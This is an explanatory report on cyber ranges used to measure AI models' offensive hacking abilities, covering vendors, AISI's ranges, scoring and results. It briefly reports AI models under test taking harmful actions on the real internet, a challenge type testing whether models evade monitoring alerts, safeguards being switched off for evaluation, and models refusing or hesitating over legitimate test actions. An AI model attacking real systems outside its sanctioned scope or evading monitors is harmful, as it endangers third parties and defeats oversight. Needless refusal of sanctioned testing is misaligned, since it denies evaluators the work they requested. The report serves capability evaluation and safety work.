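# Commercial cyber ranges as tests of dangerous AI capabilities

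## What cyber ranges are and why AI models are tested on them

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or AI models can practise attack and defence without touching real systems. *Cyber Ranges*, a short guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a range as including simulated versions of an organisation's local network, systems, tools and applications, together with a simulated internet that has its own traffic, web pages and email. Some ranges include real hardware, while others consist entirely of virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. Learners use ranges to practise breaking into systems legally, and companies use them to develop products and test their own defences.

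AI developers and government institutes now also use ranges to measure how well an AI model can attack a network, often before its developer releases it. Many of these ranges come from companies that also train or test human security staff.

### Flags, write-ups and the people who sell them

Most testing of this kind started with capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, which are smaller than ranges. Someone sets up a server with a security weakness and hides a string of text, called the flag, on it. The solver must exploit the weakness to read the flag. Marking is trivial because a program only has to check whether two strings match (Mahmoud Ghanem, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, 2025). Ghanem was speaking for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI models.

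People play CTFs competitively, and many publish write-ups explaining how they solved a particular exercise. These help other learners, but if evaluators later test an AI model on the same exercise, its training data may include the solution. Evaluators call this contamination, and it makes the model's score overstate its ability.

Before AI developers became customers, cyber range companies served human learners and their employers. NIST's glossary entry for *cyber range* still describes a safe environment for hands-on training and exercises. Ghanem thought training and education were probably the biggest market for range infrastructure. He was thinking of defenders who wanted to understand what an attacker does, and of capture-the-flag players working through modular, rather repetitive tasks.

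Hack The Box sells hacking exercises to learners and employers. It counts more than 4 million professionals in its community and releases new targets every week. In December 2025 it opened a range for AI agents, which are models that act on their own over many steps. *Hack The Box launches the world’s first AI cyber range* (Ophie, 2025) describes a product that evaluates these agents beside human operators. SpecterOps, a security firm that attacks clients' networks to find their weak points, sells capture-the-flag (CTF) ranges for training security teams. Its *Cyber Ranges for AI* also advertises much larger networks for AI developers and governments. Irregular specialises in security evaluations of AI models, and according to its *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, both OpenAI and Anthropic use its test suite.

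On the government side, AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the federal government adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reported that change in November. The center's remit, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, including cyber capabilities. Documents from 2025 and much of 2026 use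 the older names.

### One test from start to finish

A language model only produces text, so it needs a harness to attack anything. The harness is the software that passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output and prompts the model for the next command. Many evaluators call this "scaffolding". AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* uses that word for a set of tools, a prompting procedure and error handling that helps the model when a command fails.

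The evaluators then give the model a goal and a starting point. For a CTF, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company gives its Claude models a fictional scenario and tells them that a flag is on a different machine in the network, without prescribing a method. A range can start at a later stage of an attack. The AISI ranges that Ghanem described assumed that the attacker was already inside the network, because there are many ways of getting in and AISI wanted to know how well a model could then find its way around and gain more access.

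From there the model works alone. It explores the range, takes an action, reads the result and tries again, perhaps hundreds of times. One complete attempt is called a run. A run ends when the model reaches the goal, stops trying or uses up its token budget, which limits how much text it can read and write (a token is a word or part of one). Some evaluators limit turns, hours or spending instead.

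Testers set a budget of tokens or turns for each run to keep tests affordable and comparable. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes experiments that AISI conducted with Irregular. AISI's runs, limited to 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's runs, limited to 1,000 turns, cost from under $1 for easy challenges to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest. A full test costs much more than a single run, because a usable estimate needs many tasks and several runs of each. Small budgets save money but underestimate recent models, which keep finding solutions late in long runs.

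A CTF is scored only on whether the attacker finds the flag. That is too coarse for a long attack, so AISI counts steps. Its range "The Last Ones" divides the takeover of a simulated corporate network into 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test in which each run could use up to 100 million tokens. It reports the average number of steps completed over ten runs and how many runs reached the end. Some did, which no model had managed before. Evaluators can also read the logs, by hand or with another model, to find where the attacker got stuck. Ghanem also valued the logs because defenders can learn from them what an AI intruder looks like.

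For many of these runs, evaluators switch off the cyber safeguards, which are the filters and monitoring that block misuse in released models. With the filters on, a failed run could mean either that the model lacked the skill or that a filter stopped it. Anthropic says it wants to measure what the underlying model can do. AISI's *Incident Report* gives the same reason and adds that AISI can disable developers' filters because it is a trusted testing partner. Safeguards can also fail, and a developer that has tested only the protected model does not know what the model could do without them.

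Testing models with safeguards on is also useful. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes evaluations at three stages in its report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Developers test a model before applying any safety measures to find its maximum capability. They test it again afterwards to see how much the safeguards reduce that capability, and once more close to release in case later training has changed the model. Readers need to know which stage a score comes from to interpret it.

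Evaluators can remove a model's safeguards to different degrees. In the tests that Anthropic reviewed in July 2026, the models ran without filters and monitoring but kept the safety behaviour they had learned in training. For some other tests, the company uses "helpful-only" versions, which lack that behaviour too. Both kinds of model have fewer restraints than the public version. In 2026, models under test at both Anthropic and AISI took harmful actions on the real internet.

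### Why developers set cyber thresholds

Developers use the scores in their frontier safety frameworks, which are published statements of which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when those capabilities appear. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, counted twelve such frameworks in late 2025, including those from Google DeepMind, Naver and NVIDIA.

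Most frameworks centre on capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer must have stronger protections in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

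Developers set capability thresholds so that they decide how to respond to a test result before it arrives, when no finished product is waiting for release. AISI, which has worked on its own thresholds, also wanted to define in advance which evaluation results would count as crossing one. Developers could instead base thresholds on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, or on the probability and size of the harm, which is what people care about but can't estimate reliably. The Frontier Model Forum presents capability as a workable middle course, and capability has become the most common basis for thresholds on cyber risk.

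Every member of the Forum has a framework that covers cyberattacks. A model that can find a weakness for an intruder can also find it for the owner, who may then repair it first, so developers cannot treat all cyber ability as a hazard. They use their frameworks to identify changes that would give attackers an advantage over defenders, and the Forum found two such changes in most of the frameworks. The first is a model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. The second is a model that carries out the whole attack without human help, so that the number of attacks no longer depends on the number of skilled people willing to carry them out.

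AI developers word their thresholds quite differently. As of January 2026, Amazon's threshold was "material uplift" to a moderately skilled person who wants to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their use. One of Meta's was the automated, end-to-end compromise of a corporate-scale network protected according to best practice. Meta's threshold is nearly a specification for a cyber range, while Amazon's is harder to turn into one because it compares a person who has the model with a person who does not.

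In August 2026 OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model. It had rated earlier models High.

### From single tasks to whole networks

When AISI began designing its cyber tests in 2023, most evaluators were asking models written questions and grading the answers. AISI went almost straight to CTFs. Ghanem explained that AISI often had a new model for only a short time before release, and automated tests made the best use of that time. It commissioned its own tasks first, because it thought it knew better than a competition organiser which risks it wanted to model, and adapted public ones later. Hundreds of people had already attempted the public tasks, which gave AISI an existing human baseline, including how long the first successful solver took. Anthropic's first cyber evaluations, in February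 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on Cybench, a ready-made set of 40 CTFs.

CTFs had other problems besides leaked solutions. In Ghanem's experience, most tested skills only on Linux servers, though corporate networks are full of Windows machines. The networks were flat, so every machine could connect to every other and one quick scan revealed the layout. They seldom contained convincing false trails or the monitoring that would catch a careless intruder. The exercise ended when the model found the flag, so it did not have to carry data out of the network or disrupt anything. Much of the missing work is tedious, which is a good reason to leave it out of contests that people play for fun. Ghanem suspected that the important differences between humans and models would show up in this tedious work.

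He granted that each gap could be patched, but AISI chose to build networks from scratch. It ran virtual machines on its own powerful servers so that it could mix operating systems, put firewalls between machines, install real defensive tools and plant a document in one part of the network that showed the layout of another.

Companies had been building cyber ranges for years, but at the start of 2025 Ghanem could not find one that was quite right. Some suited the AI systems of the early 2020s, which learned by trial and error and had quite different weaknesses from language models. Ranges for human learners were a better starting point, but they tended to demonstrate one vulnerability at a time and made it fairly clear what the player should do. The people who could build something more realistic were mostly busy defending real networks.

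That shortage of skilled builders partly explains the role outside companies now have. SpecterOps's sales page carries a note of thanks in which AISI credits the company with "designing and building" the ranges behind AISI's research on multi-step attacks. Anthropic uses outside partners because they offer more varied environments than it could build alone, and because it wants independent assessments.

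Rising scores on simpler tests are another reason to use cyber ranges. Irregular reported that recent models had mostly exhausted its existing single-skill tasks, even the hard ones, and it built scenarios that chain many skills together. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that CTFs may be approaching saturation, where models score too high for the test to distinguish between them, and recommends environments with active defenders. These environments take more work to build than CTF challenges, and fewer organisations can build them.

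### What a buyer needs to know

AI developers already use evidence from cyber ranges built for profit when deciding whether to release a model. Whether that evidence can support the decision depends partly on the interests of the companies involved. Hack The Box's *Continuous AI evaluations* describes how Amazon tested its Nova 2.0 Lite model in Hack The Box environments as part of an evaluation under Amazon's own framework. SpecterOps offers AI companies and governments a "neutral, independently operated proving ground", which may be an accurate description, but it comes from the seller. The buyer has an interest too, since a developer that commissions a test usually hopes to release the model.

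Despite these problems, the evidence has some value, and having a developer test its own models on its own range is not obviously better. But the problems limit what a single purchased test can show. The Frontier Model Forum's members agree that a single evaluation is unlikely to show unequivocally whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold, and that developers should base their decisions on several kinds of evidence. AISI, writing about independent evaluations in general, judged the science too new to certify that any system is safe.

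## Choosing where the tasks come from

Evaluators who do not want to write every task themselves have four main options. They can use exercises that a training platform already sells for human trainees, order a new range from a security firm, hire a specialist company that builds and runs the tests, or download a range that researchers have published. Some companies sell more than one of these services.

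| | Training platform | Range built to order | Specialist testing company | Open range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Hack The Box | SpecterOps | Irregular | AgentCyberRange, PACEbench |
| Who makes the tasks | A company that trains human hackers | A firm that attacks clients' networks to find weak points | Mostly the company's own staff | Academic researchers |
| Who runs the test | The platform or its customer | The customer, or the firm as host | The company | Anyone |
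| Who else has seen the tasks | Human members and other AI customers, except for private challenges | Only the builder, if the range is custom; other customers, if it is ready-made | The company's other clients | Everyone |
| Cost and speed | Available immediately | Months; two UK orders cost £590,500 and £999,600 | Results in 48 to 72 hours | Free, apart from computing and staff time |
| Known users | Amazon, Meta | AISI | OpenAI, Anthropic | The groups that built them |

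### Exercises made for human learners

When Hack The Box opened its AI Range, Ophie said it had thousands of targets, some for practising attack and some for defence. The company then used a small share of these to compare models in public. According to Hack The Box's *Benchmarking LLMs for cybersecurity* (2026), each model gets three tools: a planner for listing and tracking its steps, an isolated runtime for running real commands against the target, and a flag checker that immediately tells the model whether it has found the right string.

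Hack The Box ran ten models on the same ten challenges, ten times per challenge, for a total of 1,000 runs. Every model had the same harness and instructions, and every run began with a fresh copy of the target. A run failed if the model hadn't solved the challenge within 100 turns. All ten challenges involved web applications and followed the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of the most critical web security risks.

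Most models solved the easy challenges nearly every time, but all of them did much worse at medium difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro solved two of the hard challenges and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved one, in a single attempt, while the other eight models solved none. Hack The Box concluded that human experts still vastly outperformed AI at long and creative attacks.

That conclusion applies to the models as their developers sold them in late 2025 and early 2026. Hack The Box uses each developer's default settings, according to *Benchmarking AI security*, a post on its blog (b3rt0ll0, 2025). The company noticed that built-in safety behaviour sometimes made a model hesitate over actions that were legitimate inside the test. Using the default settings is reasonable when the test is for a company that wants to buy a security tool. A developer that wanted to find the most its model could do would have to repeat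 the test with the safeguards off.

The same post advertises scoring that goes far beyond pass or fail, based on a log of everything the agent does. But in the published benchmark, a run counted as a success only if the model submitted the correct flag, with no credit for partial progress. Hack The Box also recorded the number of steps and tokens, but a customer who wants a finer score should ask for it.

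A training platform also has records of how people performed, which a new range lacks. Hack The Box adds to these records by holding contests. In one in April 2025, AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy challenges and roughly matched 403 human teams on them, but fell well behind on the final challenges, which took several steps. Anthropic has also tested Claude's abilities by entering it in cyber competitions, including an AI vs Human CTF.

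A later contest, NeuroGrid, lasted 72 hours and had 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* gives the results for 958 human teams and 120 teams using AI agents. The AI teams completed significantly more of the challenges. People supervised the agents, so the result compares people with AI to people without it and does not show what the agents would have done alone. The teams had also registered as one kind or the other, so the AI teams may have done better because the people on them were stronger.

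AI developers were using Hack The Box well before it had a product for them. Google DeepMind included some Hack The Box challenges in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta used the platform to test whether a chatbot made people better at hacking, an improvement the paper calls "uplift". Meta recruited 62 employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half with technical jobs in other fields. They spent an hour on one challenge without a language model, then an hour on another of similar difficulty with Llama 3 405B.

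With the model's help, the novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and spent about nine minutes less on each, while the experts completed 6% fewer phases. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished a challenge with or without help. One expert said the AI was "as bad as I am" at these machines. The design made a small effect hard to detect. Everyone did the unaided challenge first, so practice could have improved the second result, and some participants may have rushed because the session ran into their meetings.

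Meta also let Llama 3 models attack a Windows server by themselves, this time on machines Meta had set up. In 85 runs, the models found open services but failed to exploit any.

Both results are now out of date. The randomised trial in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) has a better design for human studies. AISI commissioned it from RAND, and it ran from September 2025 to January 2026. It divided 157 people into a group with AI and a control group without. On the easiest of three attack chains, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among more technical participants. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder chains.

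The participants had eight hours and used the models as chatbots. A few months later, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with instructions that required no knowledge of hacking. Newer models explain some of the difference, but so does the set-up, because an agent can type the commands itself and keep going. A buyer can therefore get opposite answers from the same exercises, depending on whether a person or an agent attempts them.

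RAND also found one model using what a different model had left behind on a target, which saved it time and money. Hack The Box prevents this by providing a fresh copy of the target for every attempt. This is a minor point, but a buyer should check that any supplier does the same.

### Ranges built to order

SpecterOps sells ranges with dozens of ready-made scenarios and will build others around a particular technology or type of attack. It can host them, run many copies at once and provide experts to interpret what a model did. Each scenario has fixed boundaries and at least one route that the builders know leads to the goal, so a model cannot fail because the task was impossible. The model is free to find another route.

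SpecterOps's main selling point is experience. It says that its scenarios come from attacks it has carried out for clients, and it calls them its "greatest hits" of enterprise compromise. The firm prints a note of thanks from AISI beside this claim. The note is good evidence that a demanding customer found the firm's ranges useful, but AISI thanks the firm for its expertise and does not confirm where the attacks came from.

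The clearest public prices for this kind of work come from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes AISI. Three notices cover the period when AISI was moving from single tasks to networks.

The first order, in 2024, was for unpublished capture-the-flag scenarios and exercises that simulated an attack from beginning to end. BidStats' *aisi dsit offensive cyber capability and agent safeguards measurement* (2024) lists a four-month contract worth about £440,000, with "Grey Swan Security" as the supplier.

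The second was for ranges that simulate critical national infrastructure. Stotles' *Cyber Evaluations* names Hack The Box as the supplier, at £590,500. A company that runs a training platform can also build ranges to order, so a Hack The Box range may not come from its catalogue. The notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's contract register, gives a term from 2 January to 30 June 2025. Bids had closed on 4 October 2024, so the department had to wait almost nine months from then until the work ended.

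DSIT paid more and allowed less time for enterprise networks, meaning companies' internal networks. Contracts Finder (2025) records an order worth £999,600 that ran from 13 March to 30 April 2025, about four months after bids closed. According to Stotles' *WP 1*, the supplier had to design realistic networks and specify tasks for a language model to perform in them, but did not have to build the AI agent. The range had to work with Inspect, AISI's software for running tests. That condition is worth copying because it lets the customer rerun the test on a new model without going back to the builder.

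The purchase price of a new private challenge doesn't include the cost of getting a human baseline, which public challenges already have because people have tried them. Ghanem said that AISI was trying to get people to solve its custom tasks so that it would have human results for comparison. He also warned against saving money by letting software assemble ranges from a stock of vulnerabilities. Such ranges are easy to vary, but it is hard to give them a coherent story in which a clue in one part of the network helps the attacker in another.

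Custom ranges can also quickly become too easy. AISI reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's ranges. It expects that ranges without defences will no longer be hard enough to distinguish between the best models, and it plans to use defended ones. Anyone ordering a range now should probably pay for the right to modify it, since adding defences to an existing network ought to cost less than building a new one.

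### A company that builds the test and runs it

Irregular develops most of its challenges in-house so that models are less likely to have seen them in training. Its cyber suite has three main kinds of challenge. The first requires the model to find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software. The second requires it to complete a task without triggering monitoring alerts. The third puts it in a simulated network, where it has to work out its surroundings and combine several skills. The company grades the challenges from "strawman", which only checks that the model can follow simple instructions, to "expert", which should be difficult for top professionals.

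Irregular and Hack The Box score runs differently, which affects comparisons between their results. Irregular counts a run as successful if the flag appears anywhere in the model's commands, their results or the model's own text. Hack The Box requires the model to recognise the flag and submit it. A model that displayed the flag but didn't submit it would succeed under Irregular's rule and fail under Hack The Box's.

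Irregular's great advantage is its speed. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours, during which the company runs at least thousands of simulations. It tests the model the developer intends to release and at least one other for comparison. No custom order could be filled that quickly, and developers often need an answer in days. But at the cost per run in Irregular's joint experiments with AISI, the computing for a few thousand runs could cost anything from a few thousand dollars to a few hundred thousand, before any fee.

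The figure of 48 to 72 hours comes from Irregular, and its customers have not published their own timings. OpenAI and Anthropic both use the suite, though, which suggests that it fits into their release schedules. It also means that these competitors share scenarios that the public cannot see. Sharing scenarios makes their models easier to compare, but it also spreads mistakes. In 2026 Irregular found that a single faulty scenario had affected several customers' tests, because the models had real internet access and mistook a real website for part of the exercise.

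Afterwards the company promised a clearer process for documenting each challenge's set-up and agreeing it with customers, to prevent misunderstandings. A developer that outsources the whole test still needs to know what is in it, so it should have that documentation before the first run.

### Ranges that anyone can download

The largest open range is probably AgentCyberRange, from Fudan University in Shanghai. Liu, Dai and colleagues built it with six security specialists, each with more than five years' experience (*AGENTCYBERRANGE*, 2026). One part tests attacks on websites and contains 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. Eighteen of these were zero-days, meaning the software's makers did not know about them until the researchers reported them. The other part simulates eight company networks with 156 machines, 113 of which are decoys that lead nowhere. In some networks, a second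 AI agent defends the network by reacting to suspicious activity.

The researchers also published the software that starts the networks, connects different harnesses to them and resets everything between runs. Instead of relying on the model's own account, the software checks for evidence that an attack worked, such as a marker file that the attacker could have left only by taking control of the machine.

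The evaluation covered six combinations of model and harness. The best was GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which succeeded on 16.1% of the website tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks, averaged over three attempts. It succeeded at least once in three attempts on 28.2% and 43.9%. Detailed hints raised the averages to 33.0% and 46.3%. The agents often failed because they never found the vulnerable page or spent too many steps on machines with nothing to exploit. They also set off traps and left warnings in the logs.

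The scores don't reflect everything the agents could do. GPT-5.5 discovered a zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating content with AI. It received no points because the researchers had not known about the vulnerability when they built the test, so it was not on their list. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped 12 network runs for safety reasons, and the researchers excluded those runs from its score. An outside group that tests the public version of a model has to accept such refusals.

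*PACEbench* (Liu, Huang et al., 2025), a smaller and slightly older project led by Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, has 32 tasks of increasing complexity. Seventeen involve a single vulnerable machine. Seven involve several machines, some of which may be secure, and in five more the model must break into one machine to reach the next. In the last three, an up-to-date web application firewall, which blocks malicious requests, protects the target.

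The single-machine tasks come from sources such as Vulhub, a public collection of vulnerable software, and iChunqiu, a platform where people practise hacking. Open benchmarks also depend on training platforms. The researchers chose the single-machine tasks partly because many people had tried them, with pass rates between 30% and 86%. Models generally did better on tasks that people found easier, although they solved a few that most people had failed.

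PACEbench combines the results into a score between 0 and 1 and counts a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the seven models, at 0.241, and none of them got past a firewall. Claude scored 65% higher with the researchers' own harness than with CAI, an existing one, and used 28% more tokens.

The laboratory published results for newer models in February 2026. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reported 0.335 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.280 for GPT-5.2. Comparing these results with the earlier ones is risky because the new tests used CAI, the harness that had done worse, so they may understate the progress.

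The report also contradicts itself. According to the text, no model defeated any of the firewalls, but in the table three models defeated one each. If the text is right, Claude Sonnet 4.5 loses about a fifth of its score and MiniMax-M2.1, a Chinese model, loses more than two-fifths. The report therefore doesn't settle whether these models can get past standard defences, which is one of the main things a reader would want to learn from PACEbench.

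The main weakness of an open range is contamination. The complete AgentCyberRange dataset is online, so a developer could train a model on it by accident, or deliberately to get a good score. AgentCyberRange's zero-days will also lose their value as novel tests as vendors patch them and details spread. But outsiders can rerun an open range's tests, examine the scoring and dispute the results, whereas with a private suite they usually have to trust the company. An open range is therefore useful for comparing harnesses or checking a supplier's numbers, but a high score on one is less informative than a low score because contamination may have inflated it.

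### Whether the sellers' claims hold up

Sellers offer four main reasons to buy: their experience of real attacks, more variety than a developer could create alone, a steady supply of new tasks, and ready-to-use infrastructure.

Building ranges takes experience, and skilled builders are scarce. AISI turned to outside firms even though it had its own engineers. But such people can also be found outside companies, as the six specialists behind AgentCyberRange show. Experience in attacking networks also doesn't make a firm a reliable judge of what AI can do. In its 2026 datasheet, SpecterOps still lists long attacks across large networks as an area "where current models struggle", although its customer AISI has seen a model finish both of AISI's ranges.

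The best support for the claim that commercial ranges offer variety comes from a buyer, Anthropic, which gives variety as a reason for using outside partners. Hack The Box says the attractions for Amazon's test included networks for practising movement between machines, different operating systems and industrial control equipment. The size of a catalogue is still a poor guide to what any particular test contains. Hack The Box has thousands of targets, but its public benchmark used ten, all of them web applications. A buyer should judge the tasks its own model will face.

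Evaluators need new tasks because models have quickly used up the old ones. b3rt0ll0 argues that agents cannot have trained on Hack The Box's weekly releases. That is plausible on the day of release but becomes less so as people publish solutions. Hack The Box also sells the range as a place to train agents, using the logs from one exercise to improve performance on the next. A model that has practised on hundreds of its targets may therefore have an advantage on a new one. New tasks are also not necessarily harder, and a weekly supply of undefended machines would still lack the active defenders that RAND and AISI want.

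Ready infrastructure is the most convincing reason to use a commercial range, at least for a developer with a release date. Setting up dozens of networks, resetting them between thousands of runs and recording everything takes a lot of work, and Irregular can do it within three days. The free software that comes with AgentCyberRange reduces this advantage for a buyer with capable engineers. AISI uses its own servers, but most developers will not have that option a week before a release. If they want a test made for their own concerns, they have to order it months earlier, probably before the model exists.

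## Judging how closely a range resembles a real network

Even a range that took months to build leaves out most of what a real company's network contains. Some omissions make an attack easier and others make it harder, so before drawing strong conclusions from a score, a buyer needs to know what the builders left out and whether each omission probably raised or lowered the score.

### The features to check

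Ranges differ mainly in the size and variety of their systems, the strength of their security controls, what the model receives at the start, whether the builders planted a route to the goal, whether anyone defends the network, and whether it has ordinary users.

Size is the easiest feature to check. One exercise in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), a study that added AI defenders to ranges, modelled a technology company's network with about 20 machines in seven segments. In the better of its two sessions, the attacker found 13 machines and took full control of 11 in just over four hours. A real technology company may have thousands of machines. An intruder there has much more to search but also a better chance of finding a machine that everyone has forgotten, so a small range isn't necessarily easier.

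The variety in a range can include physical equipment. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on AI agents that defend networks, used two ranges that each contain a real industrial control system. One controls power distribution and the other a water tank, and an attacker can reach them only through a gateway from the office network. Ghanem, describing AISI's plans in 2025, expected to imitate such controllers in software. Real hardware is more convincing, but evaluators can copy software to run dozens of attempts at once, which a single physical system doesn't allow.

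A planted route is a weakness, or a chain of weaknesses, that the builders leave in the network so that an attacker can reach the goal. Known routes, like those in SpecterOps's ranges, make scoring easier because evaluators can measure how far along the route a model got. But a success shows only that the model can find weaknesses that someone planted for it. Real networks usually have weaknesses too, but nobody has checked that an attacker can use them to reach a goal.

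A range can have strong security controls but no defenders, and buyers can easily confuse the two. Controls work automatically, for example by checking passwords, encrypting traffic or blocking a suspicious program. Defenders are people, or increasingly AI agents, who notice that something is wrong and respond, perhaps by disconnecting a machine. Ghanem said he would probably first want to check whether a model can avoid being caught by a monitoring system. Defenders can change a result completely. In one configuration in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, both AI models tested as defenders stopped the attacker from getting any flags.

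Defending is also hard to simulate fairly, because the simulated defender shouldn't know more than a real one would. In the *BlueSTAR* ranges, the defender can watch the industrial equipment directly but must infer the attacker's progress through the office network from signals on that network's machines and in its traffic.

Employees on a real network open attachments and make mistakes that an intruder can exploit. Their constant innocent activity also helps an intruder hide. If the attack is the only activity on a range, it is too easy to spot, and a buyer should give little weight to a high detection rate. The NIST definition of a range includes simulated traffic, web pages and email, but a supplier may have built much less.

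The access and information a model starts with can matter as much as the network itself. The model may start outside the network with no access, or inside it with a working account. Evaluators may give it only a goal or add hints. In AgentCyberRange, detailed hints doubled GPT-5.5's average success rate on the same website tasks.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI has published results for three ranges that differ on several of these features.

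| | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it simulates | A small company's network | An industrial control system | A company doing sensitive commercial research |
| Planted route | 32 steps | 7 steps | None |
| Defenders who respond | None | None | None |
| Intended starting point | Inside the network | Inside the network | Outside, without login details |
| First model to finish | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |
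| Result published | April 2026 | May 2026 | December 2026 |

In The Last Ones, the attacker must reach a protected internal database and copy sensitive data from it. This addresses one of Ghanem's complaints about CTFs, that they end as soon as the model finds a string. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones, and the model works from a machine with standard security-testing tools.

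SpecterOps designed and built ranges for this research. Hack The Box may also have contributed, since Cooling Tower fits the description of the simulated infrastructure that the government ordered from the company in 2025. However, the public contract notices don't name the range.

For *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the two ranges. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the oldest model, GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, while the newest, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 9.8. The best single run in the study, which had a larger budget, reached 22 steps.

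Counting steps shows whether one model got further than another on the same range, but it is a poor measure of how near a model is to finishing. AISI estimated that the first 22 of the 32 steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole range, so the last ten steps contained more than half of the work. The 14-hour figure is uncertain, since AISI later raised it to 20.

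On Cooling Tower, the most recent models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past the third. Cooling Tower has fewer steps than the other range but was harder for these models, which is another reason not to compare ranges by their number of steps.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Opus 4.6's earlier average of 9.8 is not comparable with Mythos Preview's 22 because it came from a much smaller token budget.

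A month later AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rates precisely, but they are enough to show that completing both ranges had become possible.

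### Zero Energy

Both of those ranges had planted routes, and AISI describes the company in The Last Ones as small and weakly defended. AISI then consulted the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's government cybersecurity agency, and built several harder ranges to test whether models could succeed without these advantages. The hardest is Zero Energy, which AISI described in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

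AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy. SpecterOps helped again, and the NCSC helped review the security architecture, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). SpecterOps brought useful experience from the earlier ranges, but anything the firm tends to overlook about company networks could be missing from Zero Energy as well.

The imaginary company is more carefully secured than many real ones. It has separate systems for managing accounts in its corporate, management and research networks. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and the computers run protective software. AISI also worked out in advance how someone might attack the company, and experts reviewed the design.

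AISI gave the models an objective but no other guidance. They had a machine with security-testing tools and a connection to the network, but no login details. They had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research network and prove it by obtaining one administrator's stored password data. Zero Energy is less realistic than The Last Ones in this respect, because a real thief would still have to find the valuable research and copy it out of the network, while a model in this test could stop once it had the means to do so.

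AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for four days in mid-November, before OpenAI released it (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The model solved the range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11 of 12 runs, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the other. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, though AISI thought more time, more tokens or different prompting might have helped.

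GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run, which made the headlines, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

AISI seems to have found the models' behaviour at least as striking as their scores. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, devised experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges. The range's design may partly explain the difference, since a model has less need for original research when the builders have left a known weakness for it to find. But the design doesn't explain why the Astra models were able to do the research, since GPT-5.6 Sol had the same need for it and did far worse.

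A misconfigured router in the range also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the outer edge of the network. The models still had no login details, but AISI says they effectively started with a foothold inside the network.

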